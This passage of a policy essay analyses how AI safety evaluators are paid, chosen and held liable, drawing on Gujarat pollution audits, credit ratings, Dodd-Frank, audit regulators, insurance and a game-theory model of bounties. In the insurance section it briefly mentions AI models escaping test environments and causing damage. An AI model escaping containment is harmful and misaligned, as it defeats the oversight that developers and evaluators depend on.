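Pollution also has a legal limit, which made the false reports easy to recognize and gave the Board grounds for punishing plants. AI developers mostly set their own danger thresholds, and some rely on a holistic judgement, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Without a fixed limit, an evaluator has less reason to fake a result just below a particular number, but can influence the verdict through the choice of tests or the wording of the conclusion, and back-checks on numbers would miss both.

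Random assignment needs a pool of qualified evaluators and the power to make developers accept them. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Some AI tests may have only two or three suitable evaluators, and some of them may have conflicts of interest. Even choosing randomly between two would stop the developer from picking the more lenient one. But an evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems, so assignments would probably have to last longer than one test. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year for complex work such as financial auditing.

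The Board could also threaten to close a plant that submitted no audit, whereas an AI developer can usually refuse an evaluator. Paying evaluators centrally doesn't solve this problem, as METR's dependence on developers for access shows. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator choose AI auditors or that a central fund pay them. Gujarat did both. If a fund paid evaluators but developers still chose them, developers would be free to choose lenient ones.

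The size of the effect may not carry over either. Gujarat's auditors were fabricating data on a large scale, which left a lot of room for improvement. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators fabricate data. If their main weaknesses are short deadlines, limited access and narrow questions, a better payment system would improve their reports by much less than 80%.

A trial could test whether paying AI evaluators differently reduces false reports, but the work so far seems to consist of proposals. If the effect were as large as in Gujarat, where false reports fell from 29% to 5%, about 70 independent evaluations split evenly between two payment systems would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. An effect half as large would require about 380. Repeated evaluations by the same few evaluators aren't fully independent, so a real trial would need more. Automated tests would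 be the cheapest to start with because a second evaluator can repeat them exactly, but they leave the least room for an evaluator's judgement to be swayed.

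## Rating agencies and financial auditors: inspection, liability and fines

The Gujarat researchers simultaneously changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. In finance, some of these changes came one at a time, so their effects are easier to separate. Writers on AI evaluation also often cite two failures in finance: Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron, and the credit ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

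### Enron and the mortgage ratings

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the usual account of Enron, in which its auditor, Andersen, earned millions of dollars from consulting for the company and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

This account mostly blames the consulting income, but an auditor that sells only audits can also lose a client by being strict. Enron's collapse alone is not enough to tell whether audit or consulting income mattered more to Andersen. Enron also misled credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* notes that the agencies kept Enron at investment grade, the safer part of their scale (AAA down to BBB−), until shortly before its bankruptcy.

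The agencies made a much larger mistake from the early 2000s, when they gave inflated ratings to thousands of securities backed by home loans. The issuer, usually a bank, paid for the ratings. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a bank that didn't get an AAA rating from one agency would go to another.

Payment by the issuer can't be the whole explanation. The two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), had charged issuers since the early 1970s, and their ratings of ordinary companies held up far better under the same arrangement. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), examined 26,625 rating announcements on corporate bonds between 2006 and 2012. None of the bonds defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, although the sample excludes financial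 firms.

Mortgage securities were harder to assess than most corporate bonds, and rating agencies tended to give better ratings to the largest issuers, which brought them the most business. Former Moody's employees testified that the company put revenue and market share first after it went public.

Regulation also contributed, because some rules treat investors more favourably if they hold highly rated securities. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam explain in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* that issuers will then pay for a high rating even if it is uninformative, because investors want the regulatory benefit. AI evaluators could face the same demand if a law required developers to obtain an evaluation but nobody checked its quality.

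### What happened when S&P began charging issuers

Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. They began charging issuers partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a report without paying for it. AI evaluators have the same problem when they publish their results, since anyone can read them for free.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studies how charging issuers affects ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. The paper compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout that period, so its ratings could serve as a benchmark for S&P's. A change in the economy, for example, should have affected both agencies' ratings.

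While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. In a 2011 summary, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category, such as from A to AA. The higher ratings cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

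S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were expected to earn it higher fees or whose lower credit quality gave the issuer more to gain. If S&P had become more generous for some other reason, ratings on the remaining bonds should have risen too.

The comparison is good evidence that payment affects ratings, but weaker evidence that it makes them less accurate. S&P may have been too strict before 1974, and a company that pays for a rating may share private information with the agency. Later research supports this more favourable view: after the agencies switched to issuer-pays, their default predictions improved relative to those of agencies that charged investors.

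Charging investors rather than issuers for ratings doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because an investor who already owns a bond benefits if its rating stays high. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that the client's position biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

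### Ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

In July 2010 the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main financial reform after the 2008 financial crisis. Rating agencies had long defended themselves in court by claiming that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. The Act made it easier for investors to sue, because they only had to show that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. It also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, to punish agencies.

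One provision made agencies liable as experts for any rating that an issuer quoted in the registration documents for a new security. Almost immediately, the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, and the market for securities backed by loans froze. The SEC then suspended the provision for those securities. This supports the worry that heavy liability could drive AI evaluators away.

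Dimitrov and colleagues compared 18,606 rating announcements from before the Act with 8,019 from after it. They counted a junk rating as a false warning if the bond did not default within a year. They adjusted their estimates for junk ratings and false warnings to account for differences in the companies' finances.

| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a junk rating | 1 (baseline) | 1.19 |
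| Odds of a false warning | 1 (baseline) | 1.84 |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | 2.46% | 1.25% |

The price changes measure how much investors learn from a downgrade. If it gives them new information, they should sell and the price should fall. The smaller falls after the Act suggest that investors had learned to give downgrades less weight.

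Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies lowered ratings to protect their reputations. Their evidence is that the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold in industries where Fitch, the third large agency, had a small market share. Moody's and S&P had more future profit to protect in those industries.

The false-warning result needs some care because the measure comes close to counting junk ratings. Most junk-rated companies don't default within a year, and a junk rating isn't a prediction that they will. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results when they allowed two years for a default and when they counted only ratings of B+ or lower. The unadjusted share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% as companies recovered from the recession, and the increase appears only after the adjustment for their stronger finances.

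The study also can't show whether the Act achieved its aim of keeping agencies from giving investment-grade ratings to bonds that soon default, because no investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, either before or after the Act.

Jankowitsch and colleagues studied 1,180 rating events from 2003 to 2014 and reached a different result. They treated the financial crisis separately and compared the calmer years before it with the period after the Act. After the Act, downgrades of simple companies' bonds caused prices to fall by 0.71 to 1.11 percentage points more than before, so the ratings had become more informative. The effect did not change significantly for complex companies, such as banks and firms with many lines of business.

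The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. Jankowitsch and colleagues found that downgrades moved prices most during the crisis, and Dimitrov and colleagues' "before" period includes the crisis. A smaller reaction afterwards could be partly due to the end of the crisis. However, Dimitrov and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for economic conditions, and they found no similar change around the 2001 recession in industries where Fitch was weak.

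*The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018), however, reports that S&P's ratings of US state governments were higher and more stable after the Act, with fewer downgrades. The evidence for defensive ratings is therefore mixed, and is strongest for companies in industries where the large agencies had the most to lose.

Excessive caution by rating agencies harms the companies they rate. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that after the Act, low-rated firms borrowed and invested significantly less than similar firms without ratings. The low-rated firms had the most to fear from another downgrade.

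### Why a one-sided penalty produces false alarms

Dodd-Frank's penalties were one-sided in practice. An investor may sue over a high rating if the borrower defaults, but has little reason to sue over a low rating if the borrower repays. An agency can therefore reduce its legal risk by giving lower ratings, without learning anything new about the borrowers.

The same reasoning applies to an evaluator deciding whether to call an AI model dangerous. Let *q* be the chance, in the evaluator's judgement, that the model is dangerous. Missing a real danger would cost the evaluator *M*, and a false alarm would cost it *F*. A warning is the cheaper choice when

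*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *F*, which is the same as *q* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a false alarm costs an evaluator $1 million in lost business and a missed danger costs it $4 million. The evaluator will warn whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 20%. If a new law raises the cost of a missed danger to $19 million, it will warn whenever it thinks the chance is above 5%.

In a hypothetical set of 100 models, ten have a 50% chance of being dangerous, 20 have a 10% chance and 70 have a 1% chance. With the 20% threshold, the evaluator issues warnings for ten models, of which about five are dangerous. With the 5% threshold, it issues warnings for 30, of which about seven are dangerous. Under the tougher penalty, the evaluator therefore catches about two more dangerous models and raises about 18 more false alarms.

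That could be a good trade if the danger is a biological weapon and a bad one if it is a minor fraud. But fewer than a quarter of the warnings are now correct, compared with half before, so people may start to ignore them. If the evaluator faces no penalty for false alarms, its threshold for warning falls to zero and it warns about every model. It could word these warnings mildly, writing each time that it "cannot rule out" serious harm.

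AI evaluators are probably a long way from this extreme, because they can lose access to a developer's next model if they raise a false alarm. Some liability for missed dangers would counter that pressure. It could also encourage evaluators to investigate more carefully and so judge *q* better. Jankowitsch and colleagues' results suggest that this works when investigation is inexpensive. They found no improvement for complex companies, which they attribute to the high cost of learning enough about them, and advanced AI models are also expensive to investigate.

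A fairer rule would punish careless work, whichever way the evaluator's verdict went. Dodd-Frank comes close by making lawsuits depend on whether the agency investigated properly. But someone still has to sue, and a developer harmed by a careless false alarm would need a way to complain that it couldn't also use against honest criticism. Gujarat's accuracy bonus avoided the problem because auditors lost money for readings that were too high as well as too low.

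### Inspections and fines for auditors

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Public companies must pay fees to fund the board, and they face legal action if they refuse.

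Sarbanes-Oxley left issuer-pays in place for audits, so a company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The law added an inspector whose income doesn't depend on pleasing the auditor or the company.

Rating agencies also seem to have improved in this period. Dimitrov and colleagues cite Cheng and Neamtiu (2009), who found that the agencies' ratings became more accurate and their downgrades more timely after Sarbanes-Oxley. The agencies then faced criticism and closer scrutiny over Enron, but not yet the liability that came with Dodd-Frank.

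An inspector funded by compulsory fees can still become less active. The PCAOB fined KPMG Netherlands $25 million in April 2024, the board's largest fine until then (PCAOB, *All Enforcement Updates*). In 2025 its total penalties fell by half, to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). The board imposed more than 98% of that year's penalties under Erica Williams, who lost her position as chair in July (Cornerstone Research, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity*).

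The slowdown continued into 2026. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* reports that the board posted no enforcement action on its website between 13 January and an order of 21 July, which imposed a $60,000 penalty on a Hong Kong firm and an accountant there. Given the timing, the change of leadership is a likelier cause than better audits. The number and size of fines can show how active a regulator is, but not whether audits have become more accurate.

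In June, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, also wants to change the inspections. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that inspectors will spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control. This could help them find weaknesses that affect many audits.

A British case shows the kind of misconduct an inspector might miss without opening the audit files. In November 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC, 2025), announced sanctions against the audit firm BDO and two former partners. On numerous audits between 2015 and 2019, a senior manager had created false audit evidence and caused reports to go out without the necessary approval, and nobody at the firm detected it at the time.

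Fines often come long after the work. In October 2026 the FRC fined Deloitte £6.05 million over its audits of the transport company Go-Ahead Group for the financial years 2016 to 2020 (Umesh, 2026, *FRC fines Deloitte £6.05m over Go-Ahead Group audit lapses*). In December, a mid-sized firm that had audited Greensill, a finance company that no longer existed, was fined along with one of its partners for 23 breaches, described in the headline finding as "serious and pervasive" (Prickett, 2026, *UK auditors of defunct Greensill Capital fined $922,000*).

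Such fines deter carelessness only if auditors think they are likely enough. Suppose a firm saves £500,000 a year by cutting corners on five annual audits, or £2.5 million in total. Leaving aside damage to its reputation, a fine of £6.05 million cancels that gain only if the firm expects at least a 41% chance of paying it. The chance would need to be higher if managers expect to retire before the firm is fined.

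### What carries over to AI evaluators

Jiang and colleagues' result is the most directly relevant because some AI developers also choose and pay their evaluators. If the same pattern holds, evaluators are most likely to be lenient when the fee is large or the model is close to a danger threshold. The researchers could detect the pattern because two agencies had graded the same bonds on comparable scales. AI researchers could similarly have two evaluators with different funding test the same checkpoint, and compare their conclusions over many models.

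A ban on selling other services would also suit AI evaluators, but copying the Sarbanes-Oxley rule might not be enough. A rule that covered only services sold to Anthropic would not apply to Accenture's work advising other companies on Claude, so the ban would also need to cover income that an evaluator earns jointly with the developer or from promoting its products.

Inspection is harder to transfer to AI testing because a financial inspector can compare an audit with detailed accounting and auditing standards. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that AI lacks both the criteria and the institutions to accredit evaluators, and that many of its test methods still need validation. An inspector could check whether an evaluator had run the tests it reported, kept the transcripts and disclosed its conflicts of interest. These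 checks would be enough to expose fabricated evidence like BDO's, but they would often miss a poor choice of tests, as back-checks do.

Wrong verdicts can be penalized only if someone finds out that they were wrong. A bond default is public and dated, and a company with a junk rating can prove the agency too pessimistic by repaying its debts. If a developer withholds a model because an evaluator called it dangerous, nobody may ever learn whether the warning was justified. A model that an evaluator wrongly cleared may also cause no visible harm before a newer one replaces it. Even when harm occurs, investigators would have to establish that the evaluator could have found the danger with the time and access it had.

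## Three proposals for AI evaluators: a common fund, insurers, and rewards for vigilance

A penalty makes an evaluator careful only if it exceeds what the evaluator saves by being careless. When missed dangers rarely come to light, the penalty has to be larger than most evaluators could pay. One proposal would have a common fund choose and pay evaluators. Another would make insurers pay for the accidents that poor testing fails to prevent. A third would have governments pay evaluators in advance and take the money back if they miss unsafe behaviour.

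### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator can do a quick job or a careful one that costs *c* = $0.2 million more. The model has a serious defect, such as a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, with probability *p* = 0.1. Careful work raises the chance of finding the defect by *d* = 0.5. An adverse finding costs the evaluator *R* = $2 million in repeat business. If the evaluator misses a defect, someone later traces the failure to its work with probability *q* = 0.25, and the evaluator then pays a penalty *F*.

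Careful work finds a defect that quick work would miss in *p* × *d*, or 5%, of evaluations. It costs the evaluator $200,000 in extra work and, on average, another $100,000 in lost business (5% of $2 million). In return, the evaluator avoids the penalty in a quarter of those 5% of cases. Careful work pays when

*p* × *d* × *q* × *F* > *c* + *p* × *d* × *R*

Dividing both sides by *p* × *d* × *q* gives

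*F* > (*c* ÷ (*p* × *d*) + *R*) ÷ *q*

The term *c* ÷ (*p* × *d*) is the cost of careful work for each extra defect it finds, which is $4 million here. Adding the $2 million in lost business gives $6 million, and dividing by 0.25 gives $24 million.

| Situation | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| Original figures | $24 million |
| No repeat business to lose (*R* = 0) | $16 million |
| Someone traces 80% of missed defects (*q* = 0.8) | $7.5 million |
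| Both changes | $5 million |
| Original figures, but only 1% of models have a defect | $168 million |

In this example, tracing more failures helps more than removing the developer's power over repeat business. The last row is the most worrying because the worst dangers are probably also rare.

The formula assumes that the evaluator cares only about its average profit, loses business after every adverse finding and never raises a false alarm. A smaller threat would be enough for an evaluator that takes pride in its work or fears ruin. A fine that might arrive years later would have to be larger.

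### Why a small evaluator cannot pay

Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a basic evaluation at $300,000 to $600,000, so a $24 million penalty would be 40 to 80 times that cost. But an evaluator with $3 million in assets can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". In the example, its expected loss is $37,500 per evaluation, far less than the $300,000 that careful work costs.

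Large penalties also threaten careful evaluators, who still miss some defects. If careful work finds 80% of defects, the evaluator misses a defect in 2% of its evaluations and pays the penalty in 0.5%. Over 20 evaluations, it has roughly a 10% chance of having to pay a $24 million penalty. A rule that punished only careless work would spare careful evaluators.

Losing its licence hurts even an evaluator with few assets, because the evaluator loses its future profits. If those profits are worth $6 million, the threat of losing them is large enough for the $5 million case in the table, but not for the others.

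### A common fund

A developer can take away repeat business only if it chooses its own evaluator. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, published in November 2026, Uma Kalkar and three co-authors propose to end that choice. Their fund would work as follows:

1. A law makes developers pay fees in advance. The size of the fee depends on the expected workload and the complexity of the assessment.
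2. A fund administrator, which neither developers nor evaluators help to govern, invites licensed evaluators to bid. Each bid includes a plan for the evaluation.
3. An independent committee oversees the choice. It compares prices only among bids that meet its standards for expertise, staffing and security. A developer can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but can't pick a different one.
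4. The administrator pays the evaluator at milestones, such as the end of data collection, the delivery of evidence that others can inspect, and the final assessment. It doesn't need to see the findings.

American drug companies have paid for government reviews of their products in a similar way since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues want the fee to be compulsory because voluntary funding depends on goodwill. Meta, for example, put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take the money back, but the board still relies on the company for more funding.

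Koivula and Tlaie had proposed a simpler fund in 2025, which would also select and pay the evaluators. Leading AI companies would each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, which would be quicker than passing a law, but a developer that disliked the results could stop contributing.

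Under the compulsory scheme, a separate oversight body would review a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An evaluator with serious or repeated failures would receive no new assignments and could lose its licence. The fund would also keep a reserve to pay for repeat tests, which neither developers nor the original evaluator could block.

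These reviews could greatly reduce the penalty needed. A reviewer who reads the plan and transcripts can recognise careless work even if the model turns out to have no defect. If the body reviews a share *r* of evaluations and always recognises careless work, and the evaluator has no repeat business to lose, careful work pays when

*F* > *c* ÷ *r*

With *c* = $0.2 million and a 20% chance of review, the penalty must exceed only $1 million, compared with $16 million when it depends on someone tracing a missed defect. Losing a few contracts might be a large enough penalty. But real reviewers would overlook some careless work and, like financial inspectors, could miss a poor choice of tests.

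Kalkar and colleagues would forbid pay that depends on a favourable result or on the number of failures found. A bonus for each failure could encourage an evaluator to count one weakness several times, or to run tests that produce many trivial failures instead of searching for a serious one.

The Gujarat experiment supports central payment combined with random assignment and back-checks. But paying evaluators from a fund doesn't give them access to a model, so Kalkar and colleagues would also require developers to share the information an evaluation needs. They would let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so a developer that withheld documents could no longer expect to pass.

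The fund would also become the main customer of every evaluator in the scheme. Evaluators might learn what the fund's committee and reviewers like, and so avoid unusual methods or conclusions. Publishing the selection rules and letting evaluators appeal would reduce this risk. The people who wrote the plan belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation and could benefit from the new demand.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

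Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that governments can police licensed evaluators well, because that would take the same technical expertise they lacked when they turned to private evaluators. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose money on claims, and one that overestimated it would lose the client to a cheaper rival.

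The insurer could hire its own specialists or pay an independent evaluator. It would keep monitoring the developer while the policy ran, and could require the developer to fix a fault as a condition of cover. A new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights would prompt it to reassess the risk. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to judge any model itself.

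Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they had to pay for fires caused by faulty electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, much like issuer-pays. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want an honest safety mark. An AI model may harm people who never chose to use it, as happened to the companies affected by the hacking tests of 2026, so customers put less pressure on developers to test it well.

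Insurance solves part of the ability-to-pay problem, because an insurer has far more money than a small evaluator. Victims also don't have to show that a particular evaluator made a mistake, only that the developer is liable. But Weil and Arnold (2025) warned in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. If courts rarely hold developers responsible, insurers face few claims and have little reason to pay for good testing.

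Insurers may also find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent harm. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that after some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked companies. This avoided creating evidence of negligence, but the companies learned less about what had gone wrong. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours disclosure rules and clearer liability as remedies.

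#### Catastrophes too large to insure

An insurer can lose no more than its capital. Suppose a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion in capital expects to lose only $10 million a year, because it fails after paying the first $10 billion. Its premium and its spending on testing would therefore reflect only about 1% of the expected harm.

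Weil accepts that private insurance can't cover the worst cases, and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, with public oversight of the risks that premiums don't cover. Every frontier developer could also be required to pay a share if one of them caused a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators are after an accident at any licensed reactor.

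He also argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as better containment and protection against theft, reduce the risk of a catastrophe too. The argument is plausible for a model that escapes its test environment, since smaller escapes have already caused damage. It is less convincing for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because such a model might cause no insured losses before a catastrophe.

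Trout is more optimistic about rare disasters. Insurers that knowingly cover them have strong reasons to model the danger, inspect their clients and demand safeguards. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while the latest government report had estimated once in 20,000. But nuclear insurers had fairly few reactors to inspect, and the designs changed slowly.

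Other proposals would provide more capital. In an earlier paper, Trout (2024) suggested that the government cover AI disasters and charge developers fees based on their risk. This would remove the private insurer, and even a government couldn't pay for an existential disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money, receive regular payments from a developer, and may lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Because the money is set aside in advance, the scheme doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

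#### Too few past losses

Insurers usually set prices from records of past claims, which barely exist for advanced AI. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had much of a loss record. An insurer can set a cautious price and charge extra when a developer's systems are hard to assess, which would give the developer a reason to grant evaluators access.

Trout considers the speed of change a bigger problem than the lack of records. Testers can attack a live AI system cheaply to look for weaknesses, which nobody can do with a nuclear plant, but they may learn little about this year's model from last year's results. Cyber insurers faced a similar problem when they relied on long annual questionnaires. They now scan their clients' systems continuously.

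*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is less encouraging about that precedent. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and it never developed a reliable way to verify clients' precautions. Insurers of companies that use AI often can't see which models their clients run or whether the promised controls exist. Some insurers are already pulling back. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

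Insurers therefore need good evaluators before they can supervise developers well. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), outsiders have no independent way to tell a frontier developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. Compulsory insurance would at least give insurers bargaining power. If a developer gives an evaluator only three days with a model, the evaluator can complain, but an insurer can refuse coverage until the developer allows more time.

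#### Competition on price

Weil expects competition to make prices accurate, because an insurer that charges too little loses money. When accidents are rare, the loss may come too late for insurers to learn much from it. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million claim. A careful insurer charges $11 million to cover $10 million in expected claims and $1 million of testing. A rival skips the tests, guesses that the chance is 1%, and charges $5 million. The rival wins the contract and has a 90% chance (0.98^5) of going five years without a claim, in which case its managers will appear to have judged the risk correctly during that time.

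Compulsory insurance could make this worse, since a developer that needs a policy only to satisfy the law will look for the cheapest one. Capital requirements help by making insurers hold money against possible losses. But the supervisor has to estimate those losses, which takes some of the AI expertise that Weil's plan is meant to make unnecessary.

Large companies can also insure themselves through a subsidiary, as Google and Microsoft already do for some risks, but the subsidiary has little independence from its parent. Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the developers would own together. No single developer would control its board, and each would have reason to object if another took risks that all of them might pay for. A mutual would also reduce competition on price. With so few frontier developers, however, its members might agree to be lenient with one another.

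### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic would give private bodies more power than evaluators or insurers have. They first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a low rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which could write detailed rules, monitor the developer and punish violations.

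In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue that governments lack the technical skill to write good rules for AI, while industry bodies lack the democratic authority to decide which risks are acceptable. Their scheme leaves decisions about acceptable risk to governments. They expect private regulators to compete by inventing better tools, such as software that automatically samples and checks a bank's transactions. A private regulator could work in several countries, with a licence from each.

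The government would check whether private regulators achieved the results it had set. This could work well for common harms, since the self-driving cars that a regulator oversees, for example, will soon have an accident rate. It works much less well for catastrophes, because a lax regulator and a strict one may both have a perfect record until a disaster happens. Developers would also still choose which regulator to pay, so regulators could compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark don't expect regulatory markets to suit every situation.

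### A model of bounties and vigilance

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators in such a market. A version published in 2024 applies the same model to auditors, and the model fits AI evaluators equally well.

The model has 50 evaluators and 50 developers. An evaluator first decides whether to invest in better tools and staff. If it invests, it loses 1 unit of profit but catches unsafe developers 60% of the time in the main example. If it doesn't, it breaks even and catches nobody. Developers see whether the evaluator has invested before they choose how to behave. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the evaluator has invested.

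Safety costs a developer money and slows it down in the race to market a new AI capability. An unsafe developer moves faster but risks a disaster, and if the evaluator catches the developer being unsafe, it has to slow to half the speed of a safe one. The analysis focuses mainly on the "dilemma zone", where society would be better off if developers were safe but competition pushes them to be unsafe.

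The government can't tell directly which evaluators have invested. It can either pay a bounty for each unsafe developer an evaluator catches or use what the paper calls a vigilant incentive, which pays every evaluator but takes the money back from any that fail to catch unsafe behaviour. The table shows an evaluator's profit under each scheme, calculated from the paper's formulas with a payment of 1.2 units.

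| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, evaluator invests | Bounty, evaluator doesn't | Vigilant, evaluator invests | Vigilant, evaluator doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the evaluator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row explains the main result. An evaluator that invests makes these developers behave safely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. It does better by not investing, and the developers then become unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, an evaluator that invests keeps its payment because the developers are safe, while one that doesn't invest loses it. The payment only has to exceed the cost of investing, which is 1 unit.

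The researchers then calculated how often each combination of behaviour would occur in the long run if evaluators and developers occasionally tried something new and copied others who earned more. With bounties, evaluators stopped investing and developers in the dilemma zone stayed unsafe. With vigilant incentives, many evaluators invested and developers became safer. Some evaluators still grew complacent because, as the top row shows, an evaluator earns more by not investing when developers are always safe.

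A larger bounty would make investing profitable against developers that are always unsafe. It wouldn't solve the problem, because developers would then become safe whenever an evaluator invested, and the bounties would stop. The 2024 version of *Both eyes open* found that paying both bounties and vigilant incentives worked less well than paying vigilant incentives alone.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

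The model contains no data on real evaluators, so its value depends on whether its assumptions are reasonable. The researchers varied several of them:

- **Detection rate.** A rate of about 60% worked best. A higher rate also slowed developers in cases where society would have preferred them to take the risk, which the paper calls overregulation.
- **Size of the payment.** A payment below the cost of investing had little effect, while a very generous one led to more overregulation.
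- **Number of developers.** Reducing the number of evaluators to 10 made no difference, but reducing the number of developers to 10 weakened the benefits. Frontier AI has few developers, so this matters.
- **Level of danger.** In an illustration with a 50% risk of disaster and a fourfold gain in speed from skipping safety, vigilant incentives mostly caused overregulation. They looked much better when the researchers included harm to outsiders.

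The paper also compares private evaluators with a government that regulates developers directly and catches the same share of unsafe ones. Direct regulation deterred more unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone but caused much more overregulation elsewhere. The private evaluators stopped investing where they couldn't change developers' behaviour, while the modelled government never stopped. A real government could decide to regulate less when the risk is low, so the comparison is probably unfair to direct regulation.

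A more important assumption is that the government finds out every time an evaluator misses unsafe behaviour. If it finds out with probability *q*, an evaluator facing developers that respond to its effort will invest only when the payment exceeds the cost of investing divided by *q*. If investing costs $200,000 per evaluation and the government discovers a quarter of the misses, the payment must exceed $800,000. Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs strong monitoring of its own, so vigilant incentives can't replace public expertise.

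Even $800,000 is far below the $16 million penalty in the earlier example with no repeat business. The gap arises because developers in the model become unsafe whenever their evaluator is careless, so every careless job leads to a miss. In the earlier example, careful work makes a difference in only 5% of evaluations. The smaller sum is therefore realistic only if developers can see how careful their evaluator is and respond to it. That may be true of deliberate shortcuts, such as skipping a safety test, but it is less likely for a dangerous ability that the developer doesn't know its model has.

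The same distinction weakens the case against bounties. If a developer doesn't know about a flaw, it can't avoid paying for it by behaving well when a good evaluator arrives, so evaluators could keep finding such flaws and earning bounties. Software companies already run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report security flaws and consistently find them at modest cost. According to the 2024 version, the companies offer these rewards themselves and usually face no punishment when someone finds a flaw. If a regulator began penalising developers on the basis of bug bounty reports, the programmes could develop the problems in the model. A public ranking of evaluators by the number of failures they found could have the same effect as a bounty if it helped them win work.

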